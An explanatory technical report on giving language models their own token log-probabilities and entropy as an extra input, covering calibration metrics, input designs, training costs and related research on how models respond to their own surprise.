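# Giving language models their own token probabilities as an extra input: could it improve self-knowledge and calibration?

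## What is the proposal, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a separate routine picks one. Only the picked token returns to the network as input for the next step, without its probability. The proposal is to give the model the probability of each token it has written, alongside the token itself. The hope is that a model trained with this extra input would better assess what it knows, and that its answers would reflect this.

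The problem is that language models write false statements as fluently and firmly as true ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that two models that are each right 90% of the time differ greatly in value if only one of them flags its errors. They add that users, and the software agents that act on a model's output, see only the generated text and not the probabilities behind it. The text itself therefore has to express any doubt, and it mostly doesn't. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) had three open models answer mathematics problems and give a number for their confidence. Fewer than 5% of the responses gave a confidence below 0.5, and the wrong answers clustered at the same few high values as the right ones. This report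 uses "stated confidence" to mean confidence that a model expresses in words or numbers as part of its output.

### From text to token and back

Given the prompt "The capital of Australia is", a language model turns the text into tokens, passes them through its layers and produces one score for each token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), an article on copyright and generative AI, distinguishes the model, which outputs this probability distribution, from the sampling procedure outside it, which selects the token. The simplest procedure, greedy decoding, always selects the most probable token. Others select at random, giving more probable tokens a better chance.

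Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.55 to Canberra, 0.40 to Sydney and 0.05 to all other tokens combined. (Real models may split a city's name into several tokens, but here each name is one token.) Greedy decoding would choose Canberra. Random sampling would choose Sydney 40% of the time; suppose it does so here. The log-probability of the chosen token, or logprob, is the natural logarithm of 0.40, about −0.92. A logprob of 0 means certainty, and more negative values mean less likely tokens. The token's surprise is the negative of its logprob, about 0.92. In information theory, this term does not refer to a feeling. The entropy of the distribution is the average surprise expected before sampling. It is about 0.85 if the remaining 0.05 all goes to one token, such as Melbourne, and higher if it is spread over many.

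The sampled token is added to the input, so the model reads "The capital of Australia is Sydney" when it computes the distribution for the next token. Another model with worse knowledge of geography might have given Sydney a probability of 0.99 (a logprob of −0.01), and it would read back the same six words. The text is therefore the same whether Sydney was an unlucky draw or a firm misconception.

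*Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes this step as discarding the distribution. The distribution is indeed left out of the next input, but some trace of the 0.40 could survive, because in the usual design the network's internal activations from earlier steps stay available to later ones. It is also unclear whether models can tell which tokens they wrote. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) says in a footnote that its models had no way to tell their own tokens from tokens supplied by a third party, but *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that models that have gone through later training do recognize their own generations.

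### Pretraining and feedback training

Developers train these models in stages. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to raise the probability of each token that actually came next in an enormous body of text, most of it by people. The resulting distribution reflects how text tends to continue, including its errors and half-truths. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* shows that this objective would produce some errors even if the training text contained none. In feedback training, the model generates answers and receives rewards based on human preferences between answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) or on an automatic check, such as comparing a final result with a known solution. Updates then make well-rewarded answers more probable. This often raises accuracy but tends to make the model's confidence match its correctness less closely.

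During pretraining, a model's input is mostly text it didn't generate. Feedback training is the first stage in which its input includes many of its own samples, so the model could first get much practice there at relating the probability of a token it generated to how the answer turned out.

### The proposal, exactly

Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_t$ for the token the model writes at step $t$, and $p_t$ for the distribution from which the token came. In ordinary generation, step $t+1$ receives $y_t$. Under the proposal it receives the pair

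$$(y_t,\ \ell_t), \qquad \ell_t = \log p_t(y_t).$$

Broader versions add the entropy of $p_t$, or the most likely alternative tokens with their logprobs. Here, "probability input" refers to all of these versions. A developer would supply it both when the model is in use and during training, especially feedback training, because a model that has never seen the number has had no chance to learn how informative it is. The input could take several forms, from plain text to an extra vector, which the next section describes.

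In the Australian example, the model would read "Sydney" together with its logprob of −0.92, a probability of about 0.40. This would let it tell an unlucky draw from a firm misconception. But the logprob alone wouldn't show that Canberra was more likely, because a token at 0.40 may be the favorite, if the other 0.60 is spread over many tokens, or the runner-up. To show that, the input would also have to include rival tokens.

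The 0.40 is the probability of a particular next token in a piece of text, not the probability that Sydney is the capital. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) explain that the two can differ because a claim may have many possible wordings, each with a low probability however certain the claim is. The position paper *Express Your Doubts* objects more broadly to treating token logprobs as probabilities about the world. The proposal is compatible with both points, because the model receives 0.40 as evidence and does not have to report it as its confidence. Training determines how much weight the model gives that evidence, which might be very little.

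### Three aims, and how to measure two of them

"Judging better what it knows" covers three aims, and the probability input could help with one but not the others. The first is calibration, which means that stated confidence matches accuracy, so about 70% of the answers a model gives with 70% confidence should be right. The second is discrimination, which means that right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. The third is that the model's reports about its own processing should be true, whether or not its answers about the world are correct.

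An invented example shows how much a model's calibration and discrimination can differ. A model answers ten questions about capital cities and gets six right. The last three columns give three ways it might have stated its confidence in those answers.

| Capital of | Answer | Right? | Constant | Graded | Overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Paris | yes | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Japan | Tokyo | yes | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
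| Egypt | Cairo | yes | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Norway | Oslo | yes | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Canada | Toronto | no | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| Peru | Lima | yes | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.95 |
| Kenya | Nairobi | yes | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.95 |
| Australia | Sydney | no | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.85 |
| Turkey | Istanbul | no | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.85 |
| Brazil | Rio de Janeiro | no | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.85 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the $N$ answers into bins $B_m$ of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

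$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

The constant column has a single bin, with confidence 0.6 and accuracy 0.6, so its ECE is zero. The graded column's ECE is also zero, because four of the five answers at 0.8 are right, as are two of the five at 0.4. In the overconfident column, the answers at 0.95 are all right and those at 0.85 are all wrong, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37. Putting all ten of those answers in one wide bin lowers the ECE to 0.31, although no answer has changed. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense criticize this sensitivity and say that papers rarely justify their choice of bins.

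AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is the fraction of these bets won, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1. In the constant column every pair ties, so AUROC is 0.5. The graded column has 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, equal confidence in 10 and lower confidence in 2, so AUROC is 0.71. In the overconfident column every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, so AUROC is 1.

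The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $z_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - z_i)^2.$$

A lower Brier score is better, and a model that gave 0.5 as its confidence in every answer would score 0.25. For a group of answers with the same confidence $c$, of which a fraction $p$ are right, the score is $(c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$. Perfect calibration makes the first term zero, but the second can still keep the score well above zero. The second term shrinks when the model's confidence sorts its answers into groups that are nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

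| | Constant | Graded | Overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

So the constant column is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help catch Sydney. Something close to this happened when Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a reward that penalized inaccurate stated confidence. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise, because the model kept using a handful of confidence values and only shifted its answers among them. After training, its success rate was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

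Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than calibration for deployment, since it ignores whether stated confidence matches accuracy. For judging the probability input, AUROC should probably matter more. A developer can correct the overconfident column afterwards by mapping 0.95 to a higher number and 0.85 to a much lower one. But no remapping can separate right answers from wrong ones in the constant column, where every answer gets 0.6. That requires information about the individual answer, which the extra input might supply. A fall in ECE alone would be weak evidence for the proposal, because a model can achieve it without logprobs by lowering its stated confidence on every answer.

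### True reports about the model itself

None of these measures captures the third aim. Lin and colleagues call a model honest if it can communicate everything it represents internally and does not misrepresent any of it. They note that a well-calibrated model can still be dishonest in a sense, because it could imitate a well-calibrated speaker without its numbers reflecting anything in its own processing. Conversely, a model that assigned 0.99 to Sydney as Australia's capital and reported that number would be describing itself truthfully, even though its answer is wrong.

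The probability input makes one such report easy. Asked how likely "Sydney" was when it wrote the word, a model with −0.92 in its input can simply convert that logprob to a probability. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues reserve the word "introspection" for processes that yield information about internal states more reliably than a third party could with the same amount of computation or less. The converted logprob fails that standard, because anyone given the same number could make the same report. Similarly, a person wearing a blood-pressure cuff can report the reading accurately without being able to sense their blood pressure. This is hardly a problem for a user who wants to know whether to trust the answer, but it is a reason not to treat success at such reports as a sign that the model has privileged access to itself, meaning an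 advantage over an outside observer with equal information and computing power.

### Where the idea comes from

The proposal doesn't come from any single author or paper. There appears to be no published experiment that gives a language model the logprobs of its own tokens as an input during feedback training, so most of the evidence is indirect and comes from related work.

The oldest closely related work is Rocki's *Surprisal-Driven Feedback in Recurrent Networks* (2016). Rocki trained a recurrent network, an earlier design that carries an internal state from one step to the next, to predict Wikipedia text character by character. At each step the network received the latest character and its own surprise at that character. Rocki reasoned that surprise is already the error signal in training, so it shouldn't be discarded when the model is in use. It might help a network tell predictable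 stretches, such as the tag that introduces a timestamp, from inherently unpredictable ones, such as the date inside. The network with feedback needed 1.39 bits per character on held-out text, compared with 1.45 for Rocki's own standard version (fewer is better).

The gain is modest and comes from one dataset. Supplying the surprise explicitly seems to have helped even though it was fully determined by the network's previous state and the new character, both of which the standard version also had. The experiment leaves the main question open because the characters came from human writers and the goal was to predict their text better.

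Zhuang and colleagues came closer to this proposal in one respect, because their method gives the model information about tokens it has just sampled itself. The method blends the probability distribution, which is normally discarded after sampling, into the next input and needs no further training. They tested it for accuracy on mathematics, coding and science problems, but not for calibration.

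## How could the probabilities be put into the input?

When a language model generates text, the program running it already has the probability of each token it samples. Passing that number back to the model takes almost no extra computation. Finding a form that the network can take in is harder, and so is training on it, since most training doesn't produce tokens one at a time.

### As text

The simplest design is to write the probability into the text. After the model produces "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the program appends a note such as "(probability 0.40)", and the model continues from there. This requires no change to the network, and the developer doesn't need access to its weights if the vendor's programming interface returns logprobs. *Certain but not Probable* (2025) names OpenAI and DeepSeek as vendors whose interfaces do. A model can read the note without special training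 because its training text contained many probabilities, but it has had no chance to learn how often its own answers are wrong at 0.40.

Writing a probability after every token lengthens the context. If "(0.40)" takes five tokens, the text becomes six times as long. One note per answer adds far fewer tokens, but it has to summarize many probabilities in one number. *Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of doing this for computer code, including the geometric mean of the token probabilities and the lowest single probability. If a 20-token answer has nineteen tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.40, the geometric mean is 0.95, which hides the improbable token, while the minimum is 0.40. But the minimum can make a good answer look doubtful, because a long answer usually contains some improbable token that is only an unusual choice of words. On Python problems,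 the minimum separated right from wrong programs much better than the geometric mean for Gemini 2.5 Pro (an AUROC of 0.762 against 0.580) but slightly worse for GPT-4o (0.705 against 0.729).

Text is also easy to forge. A user or the model could type "(probability 0.99)", and the text alone wouldn't show whether the program had measured that number. During training, the developer would have to leave these notes out of the text that the model learns to produce, or the model would learn to make up probabilities.

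### As special tokens

A developer can instead add a few marker tokens to the vocabulary, each standing for a range of probabilities such as 0.25 to 0.5, and have the program insert the matching marker after each token the model writes. If the program stops users and the model from producing markers, nobody can fake them. A marker after every token doubles the length of the text. This doubles the computation in most of the network and quadruples the number of comparisons between positions in the attention layers, which let one position draw on others. Inserting markers only where the probability falls below some threshold would avoid most of the extra computation.

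A model can't interpret the markers until it has been trained on them. The network represents each token with an embedding, a learned list of numbers, and a new token's embedding means nothing before training. The design also loses precision. Tokens with probabilities of 0.26 and 0.49 get the same marker, and bands of equal width would group 0.91 with 0.999, although the chance of some other token is 90 times higher at 0.91.

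### As a vector added to the embedding

The remaining design doesn't lengthen the text. It changes the vector that represents each token:

$$x_{t+1} = E[y_t] + W\,f\bigl(\log p_t(y_t),\,H_t\bigr).$$

Here $x_{t+1}$ (unrelated to the prompt $x$) is the vector that enters the network's first layer at step $t+1$. As before, $y_t$ is the token written at step $t$ and $p_t$ is the distribution it came from. $E[y_t]$ is the token's embedding, which is ordinarily the whole input. The two numbers in the bracket are the token's logprob and the entropy $H_t$ of $p_t$. The function $f$ turns them into a few features, and the learned matrix $W$ converts those features into a vector as long as the embedding, so that the two can be added.

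In the simplest version, $f$ passes both numbers through and appends a 1, so for Sydney the list is (−0.92, 0.85, 1). The 1 signals that a value is present. Without it, two zeros could mean either certainty, which has a logprob of 0, or that the program has no number, as with words the user typed. *Loopholing All the Way* (2026), which concerns a different kind of text generator, has an optional learned signal for much the same purpose. A developer might also want $f$ to cap extreme values, since a logprob of −10 would otherwise shift the vector ten times as far as one of −1. Or $f$ could output a 1 for the band containing the probability and 0 for every other band. Each column of $W$ then acts as the embedding of a band marker, which reproduces the special-token design without the extra length.

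Three features need only 7,680 new weights in a network whose vectors have 2,560 entries, such as the 4.2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-4B-Base. If these weights start at zero, the features have no effect before training, so the model behaves exactly as it did before, and training can then bring them in gradually. *Attention Latent Feedback* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which probably describes the published method closest to the formula, also starts with zero weights. It adds to each embedding a learned projection of the network's final internal state at the previous position. That state determines the whole distribution $p_t$, so it contains more information than the probability input, but the network would have to compute the probability from it. *Large Flow Language Models* (2026) also starts with zero weights when feeding a model's earlier prediction back to it.

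The input may not be the right place for the probabilities. Cai, Zhu and Arora (2026), in *The Temporal Residual*, call it "a poor place to inject state" in a pretrained network, because the first layer was trained on plain embeddings and anything added competes with them. They got better results with a separate stream of numbers that every part of the network could read. But they were feeding back a vector of 2,560 entries. The problem is probably smaller here, because two or three numbers take up much less room.

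Token vectors can also be multiplied by a factor based on the probability, instead of having the probability added to them. In *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection*, Niu, Haddadi and Pang (2025) multiply a token's internal vector by $1 + \lambda u$, where $u$ is a measure such as the token's probability and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The scaled vectors go to a separate error detector, not back into the language model. Scaling would likely work less well at a language model's own input, because most current networks rescale each vector to a standard size before the first layer uses it.

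The disadvantages of the added vector are mostly practical. It requires access to the weights and to the code that runs the model, and it doesn't appear in the transcript. If someone saves a conversation as plain text and reopens it later, the probabilities are lost unless the program stored them separately.

### Which number to pass back

The logprob describes the token that the sampler drew, while the entropy describes the distribution it drew from, as *ARES* (2025) points out. With the distribution from the Australian example, drawing Sydney gives a surprise of 0.92 and drawing Melbourne, at 0.05, gives 3.00, but the entropy is 0.85 either way. The entropy is the expected surprise of the model's own samples, so a surprise far above it indicates an unlikely draw or a token from another source. *From Simulation to Enaction* relies on this link to study how models react to their own text.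 In text written by people, the average surprise need not match the entropy, so a model that was given these inputs only in pretraining would have learned a somewhat different relationship from the one in its own output.

The probability and the entropy together are more informative than either alone. If Sydney, at 0.40, were the most likely token, no rival could exceed 0.40, and the entropy would be at least 1.05. An entropy of 0.85 therefore implies that another token was more likely than Sydney, but it doesn't identify that token as Canberra. To identify it, the program has to pass back the rivals themselves, which is easy in text ("Canberra 0.55"). In the vector design, the program would add the rivals' embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. The complete distribution would leave nothing out, but it has one entry for every token in the vocabulary. Jo, Yoon and colleagues (2025),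 in *Loopholing Discrete Diffusion*, considered passing it on and chose the network's much shorter internal vector instead.

A vendor's interface may show only the few most likely tokens, and *Certain but not Probable* warns that entropy computed from these comes out low. The entropy would be 0.70 if computed from Canberra and Sydney alone.

Samplers also often alter the distribution before drawing from it. A setting called temperature divides the scores by a constant before the softmax, and a value below 1 sharpens the distribution. At a temperature of 0.5, Canberra rises from 0.55 to 0.65 and Sydney falls from 0.40 to 0.34. Truncation removes unlikely tokens and rescales the rest. If it keeps only the top token, that token has a probability of 1 and a logprob of 0 at every step, whatever its original probability. It is therefore safer to feed back the values from before these alterations,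 although their average surprise no longer matches the entropy, because the sampler now picks likely tokens more often. At a temperature of 0.5, the average surprise in the Australian example, measured on the original distribution, is 0.72, while the entropy is 0.85. If a developer prefers the altered values, *Loopholing All the Way* suggests varying the temperature at random during training, so that the network is trained on fed-back values of many degrees of sharpness.

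The last choice is which model's probabilities to use. Feedback training tends to worsen calibration, so probabilities from the base model (the same network after pretraining only) might be better evidence about whether an answer is right. They also stay fixed, whereas the model's own probabilities shift in meaning while it trains. But using the base model means running a second network, which roughly doubles the computation for each token. The base model may also give a token a low probability merely because the trained model writes in a different style. And another network's probabilities are irrelevant if the goal is for the model to report accurately on its own processing. The model's own logprobs seem the natural default, and the base model's are worth testing as a comparison.

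### Training on every position at once

In pretraining, the whole text is known in advance, so the network can process all positions in parallel. Adding probabilities to the input interferes with this, because the input for token 100 includes that token's logprob, which comes from the network's output at position 99. That output depends on the logprob of token 99, and so on back to the start.

Working through the text token by token would give exact values but would be prohibitively slow. Duckworth, Neelakantan and colleagues (2019) faced the same dependency in *Parallel Scheduled Sampling*, where they wanted to train a network partly on tokens it had sampled itself. With a small model on dialogue, ordinary training ran at 47 steps per second and token-by-token training at 0.13, about 360 times slower.

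Their remedy also suits the probability input. The network first runs over the whole text with the extra input left blank, which yields every token's logprob at once. It then runs again with these logprobs filled in, and training uses the predictions from the second run. The logprobs are approximate because the first run lacked the extra input, and only the first token's logprob is sure to be exact. Each further run makes one more token's logprob exact, because run $k$ agrees with real generation on the first $k$ tokens, as Xiong and colleagues show for their own design.

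To work out the cost, let $F$ be the computation in one forward pass, the run from input to predictions. Training then needs a backward pass, which traces how each weight contributed to the error and takes about $2F$. A normal step therefore costs $3F$. One extra forward pass with no backward pass of its own brings this to $4F$:

$$\frac{F + F + 2F}{F + 2F} = \frac{4}{3} \approx 1.33.$$

So the two-pass method adds about a third to the training compute. If only a fraction $q$ of the training examples get the extra pass, training takes about $1 + q/3$ times as much compute as it would without the method.

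Using a frozen base model's logprobs would remove the approximation, because that model never receives the extra input and one pass gives its exact values. Feedback training largely avoids the difficulty, since the model generates its answers token by token and the program can store the logprobs as it goes.

### Self-conditioning in diffusion models

Diffusion models offer a well-tried precedent. Such a model starts from random noise and refines the whole image or text over many steps. At each step, the network estimates the finished result, and the program uses that estimate to remove a little of the noise. Chen, Zhang and Hinton (2022) noted in *Analog Bits* that the estimate was then "simply discarded", much as a language model's token probabilities are. Their method, self-conditioning, also gives the network its previous estimate as input at the next step.

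Training raised the same difficulty as above, because it handles each cleaning step in isolation, without a previous estimate. To solve this, Chen and colleagues set the extra input to zero for about half the training examples, chosen at random. For the rest, the network first made an estimate with the extra input at zero, then received that estimate and tried again. The backward pass covered only the second attempt.

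Blanking the input would be useful for language models too. It keeps the network working well when no probabilities are available, including in the first of the two passes, which has to produce sensible logprobs from a blank input. It also lets a developer switch the input off in a finished model and see what changes. Not backpropagating through the first pass saves computation and prevents training from directly adjusting that pass's probabilities to make them more useful as signals to the second.

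Later work on text used the same method but varied the share of examples that get the extra pass. *Likelihood-Based Diffusion Language Models* (2023) adds the pass a quarter of the time, and *Denoising Hierarchical Representations* (2026) lists recent systems that add it half or a quarter of the time. Jo and colleagues justify their version with much the same point as the Australian example, comparing a token picked at a probability of 0.51 with one picked at 0.80.

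The simple compute formula agrees fairly well with what these projects report. *Continuous diffusion for categorical data* (2022) gives a measured figure for an extra pass on half of each batch. The table also includes two designs that run the backward pass more than once, which takes more compute. All figures are multiples of what ordinary training requires, and the one from Xiong and colleagues is a count of operations, not a timing.

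| Extra work in training | Expected | Reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forward pass, always | 1.33 | 1.34 | Duckworth and colleagues |
| One forward pass, half the examples | 1.17 | 1.10–1.15 | *Continuous diffusion for categorical data* |
| One forward pass, about 90% of the time | 1.30 | about 1.3 | Jo and colleagues |
| A second forward and backward pass, last quarter of training | 1.25 | 1.253 | Xiong and colleagues |
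| Six forward passes, backward through the last two | 3.33 | about 2.9 | Cai and colleagues |

But two passes may not be enough. Cai and colleagues tried eight training recipes for their fed-back state. The model trained with two passes had the lowest error when it was also scored with two passes, but when generating token by token it was no more accurate than a model without feedback, because it had adapted to the two-pass approximation. Training with six passes, with the backward pass through the last two, fixed this. Xiong and colleagues did not have this problem with two passes, and their model's error kept falling as they added passes at scoring time. However, they scored their benchmarks with three parallel passes, not by generating text.

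The probability input passes on only a couple of numbers per token, while these designs pass on thousands, so errors from the first pass should build up less. Nobody seems to have measured this. A developer could do so with little compute by having the trained model generate text, recording the logprobs during generation, and comparing them with those from a blank first pass over the same text.

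## Would the probabilities tell a model anything it cannot already compute?

The obvious objection to the proposal is that the number is redundant. In the Australian example, the program would pass back 0.40 for "Sydney", but the network computed that number one step earlier from its weights and the words "The capital of Australia is". Running the same weights on the same words would give 0.40 again, so the number adds no evidence about Australia beyond what's in the weights and the text.

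Information theory has an exact version of this argument. Let $X$ be the text so far, including "Sydney", and let $Z$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For given weights, the logprob is a function of the text, $g(X)$. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. According to the data processing inequality, no function of $X$ can have more mutual information with $Z$ than $X$ itself has:

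$$I(g(X);Z) \le I(X;Z).$$

A reader who already has $X$ gains nothing from $g(X)$. (If the program passes back probabilities that the sampler has altered, the function also depends on settings such as the temperature.)

The inequality assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the problem with encryption. An encrypted message contains the same information as the original, since unlimited computation could recover one from the other, but an ordinary reader can use only the original. They therefore define usable information relative to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the reader is able to run:

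$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Z) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid X).$$

$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z)$ is the lowest average surprise at $Z$ that any predictor in the set achieves without seeing $X$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid X)$ is the lowest after seeing $X$. By this measure, processing $X$ can increase its information about $Z$. *Data Checklist* (2024) reconciles the two views by explaining that a derived feature creates no new information but can make existing information more usable.

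A token's probability is much easier to recover than an encrypted message, because the network has just computed it in a single forward pass. The objection therefore depends on how much of that result the network can still access when it processes the next token.

### What the next token can read

Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer updates a vector, called the state, at every position in the text. A layer can use attention to draw on the states at earlier positions, but only those that the layer below it produced.

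When a four-layer transformer processes "is", it has five states at that position, numbered from 0 (the embedding) to 4 (the last layer's output). The output step converts state 4 into the distribution that gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.40. The sampler draws "Sydney", and the network starts processing that token from its embedding alone.

| Layer at "Sydney" | What it can read at "is" | Layers of processing still missing |
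|---|---|---|
| 1 | state 0 | 4 |
| 2 | state 1 | 3 |
| 3 | state 2 | 2 |
| 4 | state 3 | 1 |

State 4 at "is" determines the probability, but no layer at "Sydney" or at any later position can read it. Layer 4 comes closest. To recover the logprob from state 3, it would have to do the last layer's work for "is" and then compute

$$\log p(\text{Sydney}) = s_{\text{Sydney}} - \log \sum_{v} e^{s_v},$$

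where $s_v$ is the score of token $v$. The first term is a single score, but the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, which may have 100,000 tokens. The same layer also has to help predict the word after "Sydney". And its result would end up in state 4 at "Sydney", which later positions can't read either. To leave an estimate there for later tokens, the network has to form it by layer 3, using state 2 at "is", which has been through only half of the layers.

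Deeper networks lose a smaller share of the computation. In Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, the best readable state lacks only one of 80 layers. When researchers apply the output step to intermediate states, the predictions approach the final distribution gradually, so a late state should allow a fair estimate of the probabilities. But that state becomes readable only when the network has almost no layers left to use it. As the blogger nostalgebraist describes in *information flow in transformers*, later layers read more heavily processed states but have less computation ahead of them. A probability input would supply the exact probabilities at layer 1.

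Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* that these higher states already exist when a model generates text. Transformers don't use them, so that training can process all positions in parallel. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) note in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that the restriction has no such benefit during generation, because the model has to write one token at a time.

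The missing last layer may matter more for confidence than for the choice of word. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found neurons in the last layer of several models that change the entropy of the output but rarely change the most likely token. These neurons lengthen the state vector in directions that barely affect the scores. A normalization step then scales the vector back to a standard size, which shrinks the parts that do affect the scores and flattens the distribution. Halving every score in the Australian example would lower Canberra's probability from 0.55 to 0.46 and raise Melbourne's from 0.05 to 0.14 without changing the order. An estimate made from the state below the last layer would miss this adjustment.

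The adjustment may be small. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), disabling the top three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium lowered the entropy by a little over 3%. But three neurons are a tiny part of the last layer, and GPT-2 is an old model, so this is weak evidence about how much current models adjust their confidence in that layer.

### Does returning the output help?

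If transformers could easily recompute their earlier output, giving it back to them as input should make little difference. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) tests something close to this. Its network receives each token together with the distribution the token came from, limited to the 1,024 most likely tokens. Another model supplies these distributions during most of training, and the network receives its own when in use.

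One test required two-layer networks to keep track of five objects through a series of rearrangements. An ordinary transformer solved sequences of at most 6 steps, even with eight times the training, and was at chance from 12 steps on. The network with feedback solved every 12-step sequence. The distributions used in its training came from the ordinary transformer, which failed at that length, so the gain can't have come from answers that transformer already had. In language models of 135 million to 1 billion parameters, the feedback also improved text prediction and reasoning compared with ordinary transformers trained on the same amount of text.

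Wang, Cai and colleagues fed the model's final state back into it instead of the probability distribution. Their 1-billion-parameter models matched or approached ordinary models trained on about 1.5 times as much text.

These results count against the strong form of the redundancy objection, because both methods feed back something the network had already computed. They are weaker evidence for the probability input, because a distribution over 1,024 tokens, or a state with thousands of entries, can carry the intermediate results that the rearrangement task requires from one step to the next. A logprob and an entropy can't carry much of that. These two numbers could help only if the probability itself is useful and the network's own estimate of it is poor.

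### When the number is new information

The redundancy argument also assumes that the model reading a logprob has the weights and text that produced it, which isn't always true. A developer might pass in logprobs from the base model, whose weights the reading model doesn't have. A developer might also update the model halfway through a long conversation, so that the stored logprobs come from the old version. Or the program might drop the early part of a conversation to save space, even though the stored logprobs were computed with the missing text.

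The probabilities could also help a model infer an unknown sampling temperature. Suppose the program passes back probabilities altered by a temperature of 0.5. The model then receives 0.34 for Sydney instead of 0.40. If it can estimate the original value, the difference is evidence about the temperature, which neither the weights nor the text determine.

The input can also show whether the model wrote a token. Developers and users can "prefill" a model's answer by writing its opening words, and the text alone doesn't prove who wrote them. If the program supplies logprobs only for tokens the model sampled, a missing logprob marks a token the model didn't sample. Without such a mark, models detect prefills unreliably. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 55–68%, where chance is 50%.

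None of these cases applies in ordinary use, where the model would receive fresh logprobs from its own weights for text it can still see. The value of the extra input then depends on how well the network already estimates those logprobs and whether it uses the estimates.

### How Llama responds to its own surprise

*From Simulation to Enaction*, by Asvin G. and Jack Lindsey, provides the most direct evidence. It starts from the observation that chat models make more confident predictions when reading their own text. Five models read one another's answers to the same 20 prompts, and each had the lowest entropy on its own answers. The gap was close to zero for models of about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1–0.4 at about 70 billion, in the natural-log units used above. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B showed no gap.

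In another model, OLMo-3, the gap first appeared after training on example answers, before any reinforcement learning. A model therefore apparently does not need to train on its own samples to respond differently to its own text.

A model usually assigns higher probability to its own text than to other text, so a network could detect its own text by tracking surprise, meaning how improbable each token was. To look for this tracking, Asvin G. and Lindsey recorded Llama's states at layer 21, sorted them by the surprise of the latest token and averaged each group. The averages formed an ordered curve from low to high surprise. At layer 21, the network can read the previous position's states only from about the first quarter of its layers, so it can't be copying the finished probability. It must be using an estimate, or clues that correlate with surprise, such as how rare a word is. The averages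 don't show how precisely the state reflects the surprise of any single token.

The next experiment measured what surprise does to the following prediction. The researchers took a fixed context, appended tokens from twenty different ranks of the model's distribution, and recorded the entropy of the next distribution each time. Write $H$ for the entropy before the token, $S$ for the token's surprise and $\Delta H$ for the change in entropy. The results roughly fitted a straight line:

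$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H} + \beta.$$

The fraction on the right, the excess surprise, measures how far the token's surprise exceeded its expected value. In the Australian example it is −0.29 for Canberra, 0.08 for Sydney and 2.5 for Melbourne. The slope $a$ is the strength of the response, and $\beta$ is the change in entropy after a token exactly as surprising as expected.

Asvin G. and Lindsey fitted the line in three conditions: the chat version of Llama at the start of a chat answer, the chat version on web text, and the base version on web text. The slope was similar in all three. On web text, $\beta$ was near zero for both versions, so the entropy changed only when a token was more or less surprising than expected. In chat, $\beta$ was strongly negative, so the model became more certain even after a token of ordinary surprise. Part of this difference may arise because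 all the chat measurements came from the first token of an answer, and an opening word often settles how the rest of the sentence will go.

A surprising token also changes what the text is about, which could raise the entropy by itself. To separate the two effects, the researchers left the text alone and shifted the network's internal states toward the average for high or low surprise, a method known as steering. Shifting toward high surprise raised the entropy of the output, and shifting toward low surprise lowered it. The network therefore uses this representation. (It also makes a feedback loop possible, in which unsurprising tokens lead to more certainty.)

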